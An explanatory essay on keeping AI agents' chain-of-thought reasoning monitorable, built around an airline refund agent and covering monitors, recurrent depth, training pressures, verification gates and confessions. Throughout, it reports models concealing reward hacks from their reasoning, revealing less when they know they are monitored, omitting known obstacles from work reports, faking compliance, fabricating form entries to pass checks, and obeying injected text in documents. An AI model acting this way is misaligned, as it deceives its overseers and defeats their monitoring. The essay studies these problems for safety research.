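OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives prediction scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models, where lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45% or more. Better prediction plausibly involves more silent reasoning, because ordinary text often gives a result without the working, so a model has to learn to produce some results immediately.

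draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that perplexity and ability without written reasoning are strongly correlated. Newer models also tend to differ in size, data and design, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause.

Models can also get stronger without getting better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued this in December 2026, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904 (lower is better), and o3 has 0.902. Yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, at 0.876, but scores only 137. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so much of their lead probably comes from what they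 write before answering, which a monitor can read. A company could therefore make its models stronger this way without making them harder to monitor.

The two proxies are imperfect because a model may not use the abilities they measure. A refund agent that can match a certificate to a flight without writing out its reasoning may still write the dates down every time. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no more successful at getting past a monitor. OpenAI still takes the proxies together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. That's a reasonable forecast, but tests that count a monitor's catches and false alarms are better evidence.

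### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. By September, it reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from more than 13,000 tasks for controllability, meaning how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's tests also indicate that models sometimes reveal less of their reasoning when they have information that it is being monitored.

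Yet OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more often behaves as its developers and users intend. Astra received about half as many serious flags in simulated coding work. It also resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as "approve this refund" in tiny print on a doctor's certificate) better than Sol did.

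Better behaviour can make up for weaker monitoring, but only up to a point. Suppose the airline's old agent makes 10 improper refunds in every 10,000 decisions and the monitor catches 80% of them, so 2 go undetected. A new agent makes only 5, but the monitor catches half, so 2.5 go undetected. The upgrade reduces undetected refunds only if the monitor catches more than 60% of the new agent's improper refunds.

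OpenAI's count of flags could also understate Astra's misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and raised no false alarms, Sol's 73 flags would mean about 91 cases. Astra had 34 flags, so it could have misbehaved as often only if the monitor caught about 37% of its cases. A drop from 80% to 37% would be very large, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But if the monitor depends on reasoning that newer models don't write, a falling number of flags will become weaker evidence of good behaviour.

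OpenAI found that the later GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to passages of the system card that thezvi quotes. A decision record is also a report, so an agent that could read only half of a blurry certificate might fill in every field without mentioning the blur.

### Did recurrent depth cause the decline?

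OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra, and critics suspect that it made the model harder to monitor. In an ordinary transformer, information goes through each layer once per token. With recurrent depth, it returns from a later layer to an earlier one, so some layers run at least twice before the model writes each token. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while using less memory. Running the whole stack r times changes the simplified formula from S/D to S/(rD), so with two passes the 600-step problem needs three tokens instead of six.

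OpenAI denies that recurrent depth explains the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post, summarises the company's position: neither architectural changes nor direct pressure on the reasoning text caused the decline, and monitorability falls as capability rises. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 needed six tokens for a problem that depended only on depth, Astra would still need at least three.

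Astra can't reason without limit before it writes a word, but doubling the depth could still matter. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable succeeded on 30% of the tasks, Astra would succeed on about 79%. The comparison can't separate the effect of recurrent depth from that of better pretraining.

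OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without written steps, which slightly weakens the company's denial. The finding doesn't show that recurrent depth was the main cause in Astra. OpenAI could test this by training two versions of a model on the same data, one with recurrent depth and one without, and running the same monitor on both.

*Astra is hard to monitor* suggests another possible cause of the decline, which is that newer training data contains many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. The post also argues that if OpenAI is right that capability alone caused the decline, this is extremely bad news. A company can abandon one technique, but it is unlikely to stop making its models more capable.

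Critics worry more about the models that come after Astra. If a modest amount of looping makes models better and cheaper, developers may use more of it. With ten passes through the layers, the 600-step problem would need only one token.

The dispute divides people who issued the original warning together. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang also co-wrote it, and OpenAI dismissed them from its safety department around the start of October 2026. The three believe that their work on monitorability led to their dismissals. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. In a joint letter, the three argued that companies that rely on monitorability for safety shouldn't go ahead with developments that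 reduce it further.

### Does reinforcement learning help or hurt?

Research on reinforcement learning has produced conflicting results. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on answers that software can check makes reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect. A March 2026 study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities also found a benefit. The Decoder reports that this kind of training reduced controllability, a model's ability to change its reasoning when instructed to, by more than a factor of ten. Across more than 13 models, controllability ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most scored below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, used it, flagged the mistake, and then used it four more times.

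The same models followed instructions about their final answers much more often, in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases. Models can shape text for a reader more easily than their working notes, which is another reason for the airline not to treat a decision record as a substitute for the chain of thought.

Eight months later, OpenAI's study reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. Both findings could be right. In the March study, models had less control over longer chains of thought, so training might reduce control when it lengthens a model's reasoning and increase control when it shortens it. Commercial training may also reward many things besides checkable answers, including following instructions.

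Newer models don't always have more control over their chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more than any model current in October 2026. Low control also doesn't guarantee a faithful trace. Even if an agent can't change its reasoning on request, it may leave out the passenger's gold status because it never needed to write it down.

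The evidence of harm is clearer when the reward depends on the reasoning text itself. Cheng quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run separate from any released model. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so basing the reward on the reasoning probably caused the change.

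### When OpenAI graded the reasoning by accident

A company can put this pressure on a model without meaning to. OpenAI discovered that during part of the reinforcement learning for some recent models, the graders, which are language models whose scores help set the reward, could see the chain of thought. OpenAI had built an automatic detector for such mistakes and used it to check past training runs. The safety group Redwood Research examines OpenAI's account, which it saw before publication, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the chains of thought in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

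OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those cases. The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, which would be correct if the model mentioned the goal in 1% of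 the affected attempts.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

Fifteen in a million is a small share, but of a very large amount of training. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the review guesses it may have, the affected part would contain 150 million. OpenAI tried to address this with experiments on deliberate grading, all but one of which had more affected samples than any of the released models. Various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change. Redwood considers this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but a model might learn to stop making a rare admission much faster than it learns to sound confident.

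The reviewer roughly estimates a 3% chance that the grading taught the models not to mention misaligned goals or other worrying things. Even then, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the models would still have to reason about how to carry them out, but the developers would have lost an early warning. The estimate also relies on some trust in OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the post is "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects the company of choosing its evidence to reassure people.

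Redwood thinks that more ordinary training could matter more than this accident. A new model trained on an older one's output may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewarding good-looking answers can also affect the reasoning that precedes them. The chain of thought could therefore become less informative even if no grader ever sees it.

Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

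I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the reasoning, Y is the output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If the refund agent pays half of all requests, H(Y) is 1 bit. If its reasoning always lets a reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, and the reader is right 90% of the time, H(Y | C) is about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

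The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model can't learn to satisfy one. But a chain of thought that contains only "I will pay this refund" predicts the decision perfectly without explaining it. Bakker and Anwar partly address this with tests on models whose reasoning hadn't become harder to monitor, where the training made the final answer depend more on the reasoning. The airline would still have to test whether its agent now mentions gold status.

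### What it costs to keep the reasoning readable

A developer can avoid some of the loss by using a smaller model and having it reason at length to match a larger one. The extra computation this takes is called the monitorability tax. The simplified formula suggests that the smaller model is easier to monitor partly because, if it has fewer layers, more of its work has to pass through the text.

Suppose a large model costs €20 per million tokens and writes 300 tokens of reasoning per refund, while a small one costs €5 per million and writes 3,000. The large model's reasoning costs 0.6 cents per refund and the small model's costs 1.5 cents. Over a million refunds, the airline would pay €9,000 more for the small model. If an improper refund costs €300 on average, the small model would recover that €9,000 if its more readable reasoning helped the monitor catch 30 more of them. At 100 tokens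 a second, the small model would also take 30 seconds to reason instead of 3, which hardly matters for a refund but would be irritating in a live chat.

The extra cost is harder for model developers to accept, because they handle far more requests and competitors can offer faster, cheaper answers. Recurrent depth is attractive partly because it saves memory. An airline could also lose the benefit by cutting its own costs, for example by telling the agent to keep its reasoning short.

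OpenAI wants the industry to respond to this competition with shared limits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until monitoring reaches a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability.

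Kaplan objects that perplexity is a poor limit by itself, because developers could respond by using more reinforcement learning, which can raise capability without lowering perplexity. This might help monitoring if the extra capability came from longer written reasoning. But badly designed rewards can also teach agents to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal, so the airline might get an agent that behaves worse even though it writes out more of its reasoning.

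### Does a stronger model make the trace unnecessary?

As models get stronger, agents stop needing a trace to make the right decision on some tasks. If an agent can compare a certificate with a flight date correctly every time without writing, making it write out the comparison won't improve its accuracy. This will happen first on simple decisions like the airline's refunds. Long calculations and plans should depend on written steps for longer, unless developers greatly increase the depth of their models.

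As models get stronger, their reasoning traces become weaker evidence that their decisions are right, but the people who check an agent still need such evidence. A stronger model's reliability may have improved less than its average accuracy, and its remaining errors may be in cases that nobody thought to test.

Other safeguards have to compensate for what reasoning traces leave out. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models do more reasoning that may never appear in their chains of thought, and he notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier Claude models. He still expects monitoring to catch specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping from a sandbox, if developers strengthen independent monitors as the models grow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats monitoring as one layer alongside alignment, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions.

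The airline can't build most of these protections itself, but it can retest its monitor whenever it changes the model. It should give the old and new agents the same requests, including some with misdated certificates or missing approvals, and count how many bad refunds get past the monitor. If more get past with the new agent, the airline could keep the old one for now. It could also rely more on software that compares the certificate and the booking directly, because that check doesn't depend on how much the agent writes.

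## Can an agent be built so that its recorded reasons govern its actions?

Developers can build an agent that can't pay a refund unless the facts it records satisfy the policy. For example, if the agent writes "no certificate attached", software can read those words and block the refund tool. Without this check, the agent could write the same words and pay anyway, so the trace wouldn't control the payment. Even with the check, developers can't yet guarantee that the recorded facts led the model to request the payment.

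Designs differ in how tightly they tie the action to the record. The table runs from the loosest to the tightest.

| Design | What has to happen before the refund goes out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free text before acting | The agent writes something | The text can argue for a refusal and the agent can still pay |
| Required fields | The agent fills in every field | The entries can be false |
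| Record checked against rules | The entries satisfy the policy and match the log | An entry can rest on a bad judgement that no rule covers |
| Program that separate software runs | The program returns "pay" | The model can supply the wrong facts or write the wrong program |
| Machine-checked proof | A proof shows that the plan or the checking software obeys the formal rules | The formal rules can differ from the written policy |

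The tighter designs also leave the model less to decide. They suit a refund policy with four rules, but would be hard to apply to an instruction to treat distressed passengers kindly.

### Splitting the question into parts

Early research dealt with answers to questions, not actions. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model rely more on its written steps by having it break a question into smaller ones. In one version, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In another, factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question, then uses the collected answers to answer the original question.

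They tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 with 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

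Chain-of-thought decomposition made the model's answers depend on its written steps three times as often, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it also made the model easier to sway with a wrong suggestion, and that suggestion never appeared in the written reasoning.

Factored decomposition reduced the effect of the suggestion because the model couldn't see it while answering the subquestions. An airline could do the same by giving a model only the doctor's letter and asking whether it describes an illness, so that the passenger's gold status can't influence the answer. Some influence remained in the experiment, probably because the last step shows the model the original question again, including the suggestion.

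The isolation lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with ordinary chain of thought, though factored decomposition still beat worked examples without reasoning, which scored 79.7%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions that made no sense on their own. A model can't answer "Was it issued in time?" without being told what "it" is or when the flight left. They tested only one model, now very old, and note that training a model to decompose questions might reduce the drop in accuracy.

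### Letting a program work out the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) removes the model from the final step. The model translates a question into a mixture of plain-language subquestions and code, and an ordinary program runs the code to get the answer. For a question about 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arriving, the model writes code that adds the two numbers, and a Python interpreter returns 5. The answer is always the result of running the code, so the code is a true account of how the answer came about.

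With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the method beat standard chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks. The relative gains were 6.3% on maths word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that require combining several facts and 21.4% on working out family relationships. A relative gain of 6.3% would lift a score of 80% to about 85%. The interpreter doesn't make arithmetic slips, which would help most where the answer depends on many exact steps.

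The guarantee covers only what happens after the code is written. Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim to explain how the model produces the translation. *Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a model with a logic solver in a similar way, likewise describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues also didn't force the plain-language comments to agree with the code. A comment could therefore say "check the certificate's date" beside a line that checks the cancellation date, and a clerk who reads only the comments would miss the mismatch.

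For refunds, the airline could write the program once and let the model supply only the inputs: the fare, the times, the certificate's date and whether the passenger was ill. Gold status isn't an input, so it can affect the result only through what the model enters. But if the model enters "ill: yes" on weaker evidence for gold members, the decision will be unfair even though the program runs correctly.

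### TRACE, a record with a verdict

Chang and Chang propose a format called TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence) for arguments too loose to turn into a short program. "Typed" means that the record includes the kind of claim the agent is making, because a claim about what caused something needs different evidence from a claim that a rule applies. Other fields hold the premises, the unstated assumptions that connect them to the conclusion, the evidence and how credible its sources are, and any objections. The record also contains the verdict, the tests the claim failed, the missing evidence, a suggested repair and the cost of the whole process.

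Any process can write a record, including the agent itself in a single step. Chang and Chang's own procedure has eight stages:

1. Decide whether the text contains an argument at all, so that mere description costs almost nothing to process.
2. Extract the claim, its grounds and its hidden assumptions.
3. Split it into smaller claims and choose the standard that each one has to meet.
4. Load the standard questions for that pattern of argument. For an expert's opinion, they include whether the person is an expert in this field and whether other experts agree.
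5. Run the tests for each type of claim, such as a check of logical validity.
6. If a warning flag, the stakes and the budget together justify it, have models argue for and against the claim.
7. Work out which arguments survive the objections to them.
8. Accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim, and write down the reasons.

They apply this to the argument that schools should pay for music lessons to improve maths results, because pupils who take such lessons do better in maths tests. The procedure provisionally accepts the correlation. It defers the claim that lessons raise scores, pending an experiment that assigns lessons at random, because family wealth might explain both the lessons and the higher scores. It rejects the conclusion about funding as stated. A single score for the whole argument would not have shown these three separate results.

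A storage service enforces the rule against lasting changes without a record. It checks each record against the format, rejects any that don't conform and lists the faults. Nobody can edit a stored record, so a correction is stored as a new version linked to the old one. Chang and Chang add a contract between the record and the software that acts on it, which they call a consumer. The record must stay unchanged, identify the versions of the format and policy it follows, contain everything the consumer needs, and show where each field came from. The consumer must reject versions it can't read, refuse to act on an incomplete record, and add its own decision to the record afterwards.

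The consumer also makes the final decision. A verdict of "accept" means that the claim has enough support, but an airline's refund gate could still wait for an employee on amounts above €500. How tightly TRACE ties a payment to its reasons therefore depends on the consumer. A gate that pays whenever a record exists, whatever its verdict, would technically comply with the rule, but with very little benefit.

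Chang and Chang use an invented flood rescue, with made-up numbers, to illustrate the format and show the parts working together. A prediction service gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success through a northern channel, but flags the situation as unlike those it can predict well. The claim is marked as deferred in the record until there is a current view of the channel. A drone then finds debris there, the route is marked as rejected in a new version of the record, and the boat goes south after a human commander approves. TRACE has yet to face a real test, but Chang and Chang specify results that would count against it. If one model call can fill in the record as well as the eight stages at a similar cost, the stages are unjustified. And if an agent with the gate makes as many errors as an identical agent without it, they would consider the record an archive with no practical value.

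Their formula for the expected cost of a passage is

cost ≈ c_detect + p_a (c_intake + c_tests) + p_a p_e c_debate

where p_a is the share of passages that contain an argument and p_e is the share of those that go to debate. Suppose every refund request contains an argument, detection costs almost nothing, intake and tests cost 1 cent together, and a debate costs 20 cents. Sending 5% of requests to debate gives a total of about 2 cents each, while sending half gives 11. For the airline's dates and amounts, even 2 cents would be wasted, since a few lines of code can compare them. TRACE makes more sense for a question like whether a vague letter is good enough evidence of illness.

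### Checking one refund

For the passenger with pneumonia, a record that software can check might link each fact to an entry in the execution log and put the decision last.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | Non-refundable, €420 | Booking lookup, 10:14:04 |
| Cancellation | By the passenger, 3 March | Request, 10:14:02 |
| Departure | 5 March | Booking lookup, 10:14:04 |
| Illness | Yes: "pneumonia" | Attachment, 10:14:07 |
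| Certificate date | 3 March | Attachment, 10:14:07 |
| Rule | 3 | Policy |
| Decision | Refund €420 | |

The gate then runs three checks before it releases the money:

1. **Do the facts match the log?** The software opens each entry and compares the values.
2. **Does the rule apply?** Rule 3 requires that: non-refundable fare ∧ cancellation < departure ∧ illness ∧ certificate date ≤ departure date.
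3. **Does the action follow?** The payment must satisfy: amount = ticket price ∧ (amount ≤ €500 ∨ an employee has approved).

(The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".) This refund passes all three.

Suppose another passenger cancels the same kind of ticket on 3 March but asks for her money on 9 March, with a certificate dated 8 March. The agent misreads the date and writes an identical record. The rule check passes, because 3 March is before 5 March. The comparison with the log detects the 8 March date in the attachment and blocks the payment. A gate that checked only whether the record was consistent with the policy would have allowed the payment.

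This works only if the software reads the date independently. If the certificate is a photograph and the agent's model transcribes it for the log, the same misreading could appear in both places. Certificates also tend to contain several dates, so software that only searches the text for "3 March" would find a match even if that was the date of her appointment and the doctor signed the certificate on the 8th.

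The checks don't catch an agent that records a permissible reason but decides for a different one. Suppose a gold member requests a refund with a letter saying only that she "should rest this week". The agent would normally refuse, but her status changes its decision, and it enters "illness: yes" with the quotation. The words are in the letter, the dates fit and the amount is right, so the gate allows the refund. A generous clerk might have accepted the same letter, but the agent refuses an identical one from a passenger without gold status. The gate never examines that refusal, because the agent doesn't call the refund tool when it refuses.

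The airline could narrow this gap by requiring a record for refusals too, and by using a model that sees only the letter to fill in the illness field. Gold status might still affect whether the agent asks for a better letter.

In this example, if the software can get every fact from the log, it can fill in the record and decide the case without the agent's reasons. The agent's account is useful mainly for entries like "illness", which require a judgement that a passenger might later dispute, but the software is worst at checking those entries.

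### What a machine-checked proof adds

The checks above examine one refund at a time. A proof can cover every path through a plan before the agent does anything. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, turn a written policy into logical formulas. One of their airline rules says that a refund has to be based on an actual booking:

∀c : Refund. ∃c′ : Lookup. result(c′) ⇝ amount(c) ∧ booking(c′) = booking(c)

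Every refund call must take its amount from the result of a lookup of the same booking. An agent that guesses €420 breaks this rule even if the guess is right.

A model then writes a plan as a kind of flowchart in which each step has a condition. Dafny, an automatic proof checker, tests whether every tool call would have valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every route through it obeys the policy. In one example, a plan for cancelling a booking checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but not whether she has already flown part of the trip. Dafny rejects the plan before the agent acts on the booking, and the model has to repair it. If the model runs out of attempts, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan. A monitor therefore also checks each tool call as it happens and blocks any that would break a formula.

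He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations, while the alternatives followed the rules at most 93% of the time. Because the monitor blocks exactly those calls that would count as violations, the effect on task success is more informative than the perfect score. Soteria beat the best alternative on task success by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. He and colleagues attribute this to the plan, which gives the agent an approved way to continue after a call is blocked.

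A guard without such a plan seems to improve compliance but little else. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that its checking procedure matches the formal meaning of the rules. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, small models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it, but their success rate didn't change significantly. The two studies used different models and comparisons, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, an airline that wants more correct refunds as well as fewer forbidden ones should probably give its agent a checked plan.

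Even in Soteria, the plan doesn't fully govern the agent. By default, the agent sees the remaining steps as guidance and can choose any call the monitor allows. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only plan steps whose conditions hold. That mode comes closest to making recorded reasons control the action, because the software applies the conditions written in the plan.

Checking can take little computation. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into simple gates in front of an agent's tools, and it tests the rules for structural faults in milliseconds because the test uses neither a model nor a prover. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports that having a model extract the facts and a logic program apply the rules improved decisions on objective policies while using a fraction of the usual tokens. The benefit was limited for subjective policies, such as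 whether a message is meant to cause harm, because the model made mistakes when it extracted the facts. The airline should likewise expect more benefit for its date rules than for its judgement about illness.

### When the formal rule isn't the written rule

Someone has to translate the policy into logic, and a proof can't correct a mistake in the translation. For example, the policy requires the passenger to cancel before departure, which a programmer who stores only dates would write as "cancellation date < departure date". Every proof about the software would still hold, but a passenger who wakes up ill on the day of an afternoon flight and cancels at 8 a.m. would lose the refund the policy entitles her to.

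Models fairly often make structural mistakes when they turn policies into rules. *NOMOS* had to repair or reject 29 of 79 candidate rules from an airline policy and 7 of 53 from a retail one. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model made authentication a precondition for every tool, including the two that perform it, so the agent could never have started. An automatic check can find this kind of deadlock from the list of tools, but it can't find a rule that runs without problems and misstates the policy.

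In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a retail policy that allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original source of payment, and writes a formal specification of the rule. It then writes checking code in Lean, with a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof doesn't establish that the specification matches the policy, so it would still succeed if the specification mistakenly allowed refunds to any card on the customer's account.

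Asking the model to explain its understanding first may not help much. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), researchers had models explain 587 formal policies about who may use which computer resources, then rebuild each policy from their own explanation. The rebuilt policies often differed in meaning from the originals.

*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a smaller model to translate natural language into formulas more accurately than a prompted frontier model, at between a fifth and a twentieth of the running cost. But the airline translates its four rules once and reuses them for every passenger, so it has little reason to reduce that cost. In a study by He and colleagues, people checked each policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data had a formula, provided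 that a record of tool calls could show whether the agent obeyed the rule. This check might take an afternoon for a short refund policy.

### Does the agent just fill in the form?

An agent that has already settled on a refund can fill in the required fields with whatever will pass the gate. Chang and Chang acknowledge this in their list of limits. They write that gates "verify field consistency, not field truth", so an agent that fabricates its evidence can pass all of them.

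A helpful error message can make this worse. If it states that the certificate's date must be no later than 5 March, it reveals which date the agent needs to enter. The remedy is to take facts from a source the agent can't write to. The gate in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) rebuilds its facts from the conversation before each tool call and records where each one came from. Text that arrives through a tool never counts as the user's request, so "approve this refund" in tiny print on a certificate wouldn't count as a request from the passenger. The gate can still let a planted instruction through if the user has already asked for that kind of change, or if the planted payee is already in the account's history.

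*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the form to a second model, which must mark each requirement as met or not met. It may trust only values that tool results confirm, and it must mark any required step that the agent skipped as not met. The second model isn't trying to complete the refund, which removes one source of distorted answers, but it can still misjudge a vague letter. The version that produced *PolicyGuard*'s main results treats the checklist as advice and also gives the model the full policy text, so those results don't show what a rigid form achieves.

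Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence against the objection, since requiring the model to reason through questions and answers made its final answer depend more on the text it wrote. The experiment also gives the objection some support, because this requirement did nothing to stop the user's suggestion from shaping that text.

The choice of fields probably matters as well. A form that accepts only "yes" or "no" for illness pushes the agent to claim more certainty than a vague letter justifies. TRACE's "defer" verdict gives the agent an honest alternative, and requires it to name the missing evidence. To test whether the agent reads the certificates, the airline can also replace some of them in old cases with blank pages. If the agent still enters "illness: yes" for those cases, it isn't reading them.

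### Asking for a report afterwards

An agent has a reason to distort its record if the record must pass a check before the agent can finish the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that reason. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. In training, a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

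In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this, but wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences as if it had. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all runs, so the share of violations that the model hid or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of runs, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

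In a further experiment, the model learned to exploit a weak grader in its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the second reward. Confessions also remained effective when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they could become more useful as written reasoning becomes less informative. However, OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on relatively little data.

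Confessions don't discourage the bad behaviour itself. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. The model receives a reward for confessing and keeps any reward it got by misbehaving.

The two kinds of report would catch different errors at the airline. Almost all the missed confessions came from models that were confused or had failed to detect a mistake. An agent that misreads 8 March as 3 March would therefore report that it followed rule 3 without detecting its error, but the comparison with the log would stop the payment. The checks find nothing wrong when the letter only recommends rest, but a confession might list the case as a difficult call, and a clerk could look again. Neither report is likely to reveal the influence of gold status if the model doesn't detect it. OpenAI's tests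 measured whether models admit to breaking instructions, not whether they can identify everything that influenced their decisions.

To stop a wrong refund, the airline would have to hold the payment until it had read the confession, just as it would for a monitor's verdict. It would also have to be careful about further training, because rewarding the agent for completed refunds would penalize every honest report that delayed one, and the agent would learn to report less.

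## Can an outsider audit the trace, and does any law require one?

Gates, monitors and confessions are all tools for the airline. But a passenger it refused in March may hire a lawyer in September, and the lawyer will want to check the decision without taking the airline's word for it. If the airline kept good logs, the lawyer can usually reconstruct what the agent did, but will rarely get to read its chain of thought, because the companies that sell the leading models withhold it. The main European and American rules on such decisions require companies to log events or give reasons, but none of them expressly requires anyone to keep a model's reasoning.

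### Five conditions and how to test them

An auditor needs a record that is complete, unaltered, accessible, linked to its evidence and reproducible. The order matters because proving that nobody altered a log is of little use if the airline never logged its refusals.

| Condition | What the lawyer needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A record of every request, including refused ones | Pick requests from a source outside the log, such as passengers' emails, and look for each one |
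| Unaltered | The same text that the system stored on the day | Compare the record's digital fingerprint with a copy that someone else holds |
| Accessible | A readable copy in time to use it | Ask for ten records and see how many arrive, how soon and with what missing |
| Linked to evidence | A path from each fact to the booking or certificate behind it | Open the sources for a sample of records and compare the values |
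| Reproducible | The same result when someone repeats the check | Give the recorded facts and the policy to a second reviewer, and rerun the agent on the same inputs |

A fairly small sample can expose an incomplete log. If a share f of requests is missing from the log, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 2% missing, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of revealing a gap. The bank's list of refunds would be a poor source for the sample because it contains no refusals.

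The fingerprint in the second test is a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A log can chain these strings together:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

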